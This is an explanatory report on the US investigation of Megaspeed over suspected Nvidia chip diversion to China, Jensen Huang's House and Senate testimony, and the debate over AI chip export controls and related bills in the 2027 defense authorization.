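Most of what is officially known about the Megaspeed investigation comes from a statement that the Commerce and Justice departments released on 16 November. The departments said they do not usually comment on open investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate information (Department of Justice, 2026). Investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export control breaches and suspected diversion, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*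 (2026).

In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month, US agents and Singapore officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). She is not related to Jensen Huang. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation.

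Prosecutors had made no charges public by 1 December, and Singapore's police had found no offence, though they are still investigating. The allegations that Megaspeed sent chips to China and that Alice Huang spied for China therefore remain unproven.

### Moolenaar's complaint against Commerce

In the same interview, Moolenaar asked why Commerce had gone a year without updating its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. He thought Megaspeed belonged on the list because it was working with Alibaba, which the Pentagon has designated a Chinese military company. He also asked why Commerce had not investigated Megaspeed thoroughly, why the department had opposed export controls so firmly, and how much Jensen Huang had influenced it.

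Part of the explanation is that Commerce had been investigating since 2024, according to the official timeline. An agency may have good reason to keep a suspect off a public list, since listing a company warns it. But Megaspeed knew it was under suspicion by June 2025, when officials interviewed Alice Huang, so secrecy doesn't explain the next 17 months. Alibaba's designation is a reason to worry about who used the chips, but it doesn't show that the military did.

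Commerce could also have sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one and blocked sales to Megaspeed voluntarily, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia blocked them a month after Commerce asked for the sales records, so it had at least an informal warning. On 1 December Scott told Lutnick to preserve the department's records on Megaspeed and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since the start of 2025. Representative Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to know why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns.

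The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in the case in August 2025 and said he had permission from Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

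### Huang's resignation and return

On 29 October 2026, after The New York Times reported that the government was investigating a Megaspeed executive for spying, Huang called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual" and said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). By then, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 16 months. Huang later told the House that he had learned of the block only after it began and did not know the reason for it.

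Huang resigned on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over. He returned before the end of the month, with President Trump's involvement. Huang told the House that Vice President JD Vance had called him and offered the administration's help in reassuring Nvidia's board that Huang was not a security risk and had done nothing unlawful. Vance made the offer while the criminal investigation of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, was still open.

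### The House interviews

Moolenaar's committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee jointly interviewed Huang under oath, behind closed doors, for about 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement Huang said he believed that Nvidia had obeyed all export control laws, that it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any.

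Both parties agree that Huang softened his position on smuggling. Meeks said that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". The Republican summary is more cautious, saying that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, and that he would not say whether he stood by his 2025 statement.

Huang also said that Nvidia had found no evidence of smuggling on its visits to Megaspeed. But he could not tell the committees how many chips Nvidia had sold to the company, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it had stopped selling. A month earlier, he had cited a complete count of those chips as proof that nothing was wrong. Nvidia may have made that count and Huang may not have remembered the total, but then he was vouching for work whose details he did not know.

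Huang had earlier spoken confidently about military use, but he testified that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips, was unfamiliar with the military uses of his company's technology, and would defer to the government. That evening, in a statement from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar called him "very naive" and said he had found it hard to believe that Huang was oblivious to Chinese espionage.

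Lawmakers were concerned that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China, and that Beijing could have used it to blackmail him or influence American export policy. He denied giving her confidential information and said she had never lobbied him on export controls. Meeks also pressed him on Nvidia's $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom, which came a month before Trump approved H200 sales. Huang said the donation and the approval were unrelated.

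Huang repeatedly referred questions about compliance, customer checks and Megaspeed to Teter, whom the committees interviewed on 2 December. Teter's evidence could matter more than Huang's, because Teter ran the compliance work and, if the Times is right, dealt directly with the investigators.

### The Senate hearing and the transcript

Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, and he blamed the complexity of the supply chain, according to Free Press Journal's *'Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips'* (2026). This reversed his 2025 position, but he did not admit that Nvidia smuggles chips or knowingly supplies smugglers. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China.

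In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone. He said Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. The company had also developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggled chips. Huang admitted that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

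The committees released a redacted transcript of the House interview on 4 December. In its 253 pages, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times by the committees' count, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The two chairmen accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

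US export rules treat a company as knowing something if it was aware of a high probability that it was true, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided the facts. Huang's main denial is that Nvidia never sold to a customer it believed was diverting chips. That would be a weak defence if investigators found that Nvidia had ignored warning signs about Megaspeed, but a good one if Nvidia had made serious checks and Megaspeed had deceived it. Huang could not remember the checks, so both remain possible.

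On 6 December, Moolenaar said on television that Huang "certainly didn't tell us the whole truth" and that there were discrepancies between Huang's House and Senate testimony (ABC News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'certainly didn't tell us the whole truth'*, 2026). *'Do you have a memory disorder?'* (Ma, 2026) identified the clearest discrepancy, which concerns dates in Huang's personal life and has no direct bearing on chips.

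Huang's prepared statements also differ on Megaspeed. On Tuesday he said that, to the best of his knowledge, the company "did not divert chips to China". On Thursday he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, and that he wanted to find out the truth about recent reports. The written Senate statement also omits his earlier assertion that Nvidia had complied with every export control law. Huang was no longer vouching for Megaspeed, five weeks after he had said that Nvidia had counted all its chips. The change does not show that either statement was false, and lawyers may have advised more careful wording after 11 hours of questions.

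## Should America sell its AI technology abroad, and who should set the limits?

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser until March 2026, thought the United States would win the AI race if the rest of the world built on American technology. In a 2025 talk covered by MeriTalk, he said it would be a win if American technology made up, say, 80% of the world's computing power in five years. CIO Dive quoted him as saying that if Huawei had 80% of the market instead, "that means we lost". "The metric is market share," his colleague Sriram Krishnan said in September 2025, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Krishnan suggested measuring it by the number of tokens each country's technology produces, though nobody has good figures for Chinese systems.

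The administration turned this idea into policy on 23 July 2025, when it launched its AI plan at an event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order on exporting the American AI stack, meaning US chips, cloud services, models and software offered together to foreign buyers. Under the order, the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose packages for particular countries, and the government would offer them help with financing. The packages must comply with export controls, so the order did not itself open the Chinese market to any restricted chip.

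Opening the Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott said the AI race was "not simply about market share", according to the transcript Hendrix published.

Moolenaar also measures success differently, by comparing each country's computing power. If Huawei made 200,000 of its 910C chips in a year and Nvidia sold China 200,000 H200s, American chips would supply 55% of China's new computing power instead of none. That would be a gain by Sacks's measure but a loss by Moolenaar's, because the sales would more than double China's new computing power. The measures would conflict less if each H200 took a sale from Huawei, which is unlikely while Huawei can't meet demand.

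### Allies and the Gulf

Exports to friendly countries are easier to defend. In the same talk, Sacks complained that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had created a "huge global regulatory regime" for chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, the month Trump toured the Gulf and announced large AI projects there. That November, Commerce authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Gulf companies could now get chips that the administration would not let China buy.

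Moolenaar objected to the Gulf deals over safeguards. In May 2025 he warned that new sales there, with the old rule gone and no replacement yet, gave the Chinese Communist Party an opening to exploit. Sacks thought the danger of smuggling was small. Reuters reported him saying in June 2025 that the chips sit in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector can check that they are still there.

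The Megaspeed affair has weakened that argument, and counting racks does not address remote access. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the new licence requirements of November 2026 the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The requirements revived part of what the Diffusion Rule had tried to do, but they exempt American-owned buyers, which fits Sacks's approach because American cloud companies can keep expanding abroad.

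### Where Sacks and Lutnick drew the line on China

Sacks favored some limits on sales to China. "We don't want our advanced semiconductors going to our global adversaries," he said in the 2025 talk. That July he defended H20 sales as a way to keep Huawei from having the whole Chinese market to grow in. In October, responding to people who wanted a harder line, he called himself "a China hawk" in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

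His principle stayed the same, but it came to allow more powerful chips. In July 2025 the administration was willing to sell China the H20, and by December it was willing to sell the far stronger H200. "Advanced" had come to mean Nvidia's newest generation. A limit defined that way rises whenever Nvidia launches a new product, even if Chinese factories have made no progress, whereas Moolenaar's proposed threshold would rise only when China's own chips improved. Moolenaar also accepted some sales of inferior chips, so much of his disagreement with the White House in 2025 was over which benchmark to use.

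Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons for the H20 decision. He told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to the American technology stack. He also presented the sales as part of the deal over rare earths. These reasons can lead to different limits. To make Chinese developers dependent, officials should choose whatever chip keeps them on Nvidia's software, whereas a limit set as part of a trade deal depends on what Beijing can offer and how badly Washington needs it.

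Huang has cast doubt on the plan to keep China dependent on weaker products. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could not "degrade" the chips it sells to China because buyers there would not accept them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race* (2025). If he is right, Nvidia will have to offer increasingly advanced chips to keep its Chinese customers.

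Selling a full stack is also different from selling only chips. A Gulf buyer may take American chips, cloud services and models together, while DeepSeek and Moonshot buy or rent chips to build models that compete with American ones. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models on several benchmarks in July 2026, Sacks, by then an outside adviser, called it "concerning" and used it to argue for light regulation at home, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But if foreign developers choose Kimi, America loses market share in models regardless of who made the chips.

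Moolenaar and Sacks mostly made these arguments without addressing each other. Moolenaar sent his letters to Lutnick, and Sacks answered China hawks as a group. Moolenaar came closest to a direct reply in a December 2025 letter to Lutnick, which disputed the White House's reported assessment of Huawei.

### The bills

Of the five proposals that matter most here, three are candidates for the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes their terms as of 4 December. *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the cloud bill.

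| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips before sellers export them to China and similar countries | Dropped from the 2026 defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | House committee approval in March 2026; proposed for the 2027 NDAA |
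| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | House committee approval in January 2026; proposed for the 2027 NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines in China | Proposed for the 2027 NDAA |
| Moolenaar–Gottheimer cloud bill | Make American cloud companies check who is renting their chips | Announced in June 2026 |

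Moolenaar sponsored a House version of the GAIN AI Act, which would put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones, and the Senate included the idea in the defense bill it passed in October 2025. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. Huang said the bill would hurt the United States more than the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final defense bill.

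The January 2026 rule on H200 sales keeps a weaker version of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that they will not delay American orders. This gives American buyers less than a right of first refusal, and Commerce could remove the condition at any time. Moolenaar was still asking for American companies to have "first access" in November 2026.

**Location checks.** Moolenaar was an original co-sponsor of the House version of the Chip Security Act. One way to check a chip's location is to have it answer a coded message from a trusted server. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

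maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A response from Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow response proves much less, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

The bill does not require this method. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version also lets Commerce choose periodic on-site audits. The text does not require the audits to be unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to bring chips back or hide evidence. Commerce would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. The objection about audits is a good one, though Commerce could meet it by ordering surprise inspections.

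Nvidia's main objection in 2025 was to building tracking or shut-off features into chips, which it said would create security weaknesses and damage trust in American technology. China's internet regulator lent some support to that objection in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20. But Nvidia has since built a tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, and on 30 November 2026 it said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use it. The software tracks more than 100,000 chips, according to Patience, a technology analyst, far fewer than the nearly 880,000 H200-class chips that Commerce had approved by May. Huang told the Senate that some customers and countries might refuse the software, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). If the law required it, they at least could not avoid it by switching to another American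 supplier.

In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a veto over some AI chip exports. Days earlier, Sacks had endorsed a social media post that called the bill a plot by Trump's opponents to undermine his authority, Reuters reported. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that Congress should oversee sales of chips with military uses much as it already oversees arms sales.

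That comparison also shows the limits of the 30-day review. Congress can block an arms sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. If the chip bill works similarly, the review would delay licences and make them public, but a determined president could usually issue them anyway. The outright ban on Blackwell-class chips would be much harder to get around.

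The MATCH Act is aimed at Huawei's suppliers rather than its customers. It would restrict chipmaking equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line. Negotiators replaced the bill's complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. Moolenaar's committee had called for wider equipment controls in October 2025, after finding that Chinese companies spent $38 billion in a year on tools from five leading makers.

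This bill is the most direct answer to Huang's warning that Huawei will fill any gap Nvidia leaves, because Huawei will take longer to do so if its factories can't get or maintain the machines they need. However, the cost falls largely on allies. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and the Dutch government may not want to follow a deadline set in Washington.

In June 2026, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced their bill on renting chips through the cloud. Moolenaar said it would require companies to protect their products by "simply verifying the identity of their users". The bill covers American cloud companies, so it would not apply to a foreign one such as Megaspeed. The November rule does apply to foreign companies, by controlling the chips they buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act now also includes remote-access language backed by Senator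 Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania.

### The 2027 defense bill

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the bill is a good way to pass measures that might never get a vote of their own. In June 2026, Elizabeth Warren and other members of the Senate Banking Committee called for a session to amend and vote on the chip bills (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). In July, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were part of the same push. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

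Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. Negotiators still had to agree on a joint text, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped a year earlier. Mills (2026) wrote in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

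After the news about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that it had made chip legislation more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting exports, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The news changed the politics more than the arguments, because the case for banning Blackwell sales is about what the chips can do and the relationship makes it neither stronger nor weaker.

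Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed, because his committee handles export controls in the Senate. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that this was the first time he had signalled support for the bills. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures, but by 4 December they had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

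Some conservatives wanted a defense bill without chip provisions. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. There is also a procedural case for a clean bill, because members who would reject a chip bill on its own may feel unable to vote against the whole defense bill, and the usual bargaining over details then happens in private. On the other side, Scissors and Wong wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

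Huang's opposition had softened by the time of the hearing. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill the year before, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang answered that he did not recall the comment, so it is unclear how far his support goes. He still thinks American companies should be able to sell older chips abroad if the government permits it, a position Senator Katie Britt of Alabama called "totally unacceptable".

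Nvidia has less to lose from the ban than it did in 2025, since the administration already forbids Blackwell sales to China and the company has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The 30-day review matters more because it would apply to older chips such as the H200.

The White House had not taken a public position on the bills by 3 December. A spokesman told Newsweek that day that the administration had been "very consistent" in wanting the most advanced chips to go to American innovators and not to "Chinese shell companies". That statement is consistent with signing a ban on Blackwell sales, but also with preferring to leave the decision to the president. Congress might override a veto. Many Republicans were signalling support for the bills in late November, possibly enough for a two-thirds majority, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges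 to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defense bill at the end of his first term.

### Why Moolenaar wants a statute

In a November 2026 television interview, excerpted by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar said he wanted to codify Trump's policies because businesses need certainty and policy should continue from one administration to the next. He compared chip controls with the administration's rules on investment in China and on biosecurity. He also praised the administration for prohibiting sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips, which he called "crown jewels".

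Codification is a fair description of the Blackwell ban, which would turn an existing policy into law, but it fits the rest less well. Trump also allowed sales of the H20 and H200 over Moolenaar's objections, and the 30-day review would let Congress challenge licences that Trump's policy permits. Moolenaar wants to codify the restrictions but not the exceptions. Calling the bills codification makes it easier for Republicans to support them without appearing to oppose the president.

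The dates weaken the argument about continuity. If the Blackwell ban took effect at the end of 2026 and lasted the minimum 18 months, it could end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. Unless Congress extended it, the ban would bind Trump but not his successor. Binding Trump may still matter a good deal to Moolenaar. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow sales of a weakened Blackwell chip to China, and he has previously relaxed the rules after meeting Huang. During those 18 months, he could not offer Blackwells to Beijing in exchange for rare earths or anything else.

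A president would lose some flexibility if the facts changed, for instance if Huawei began to produce comparable chips in large numbers. An expiry date limits that risk, because Congress would have to review the evidence again before renewing the ban. Moolenaar's own threshold would have adjusted every year, which is arguably better than a fixed ban on one class of chip, but the Commerce Department would have made the annual decision.

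Moolenaar also has little time, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and Republicans will lose their committee chairs. Warren backs all three measures, so the bills would probably survive the change, but Moolenaar would no longer lead the investigation of the department that would have to enforce them. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December and says he will attend. After he appeared to waver, the Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.
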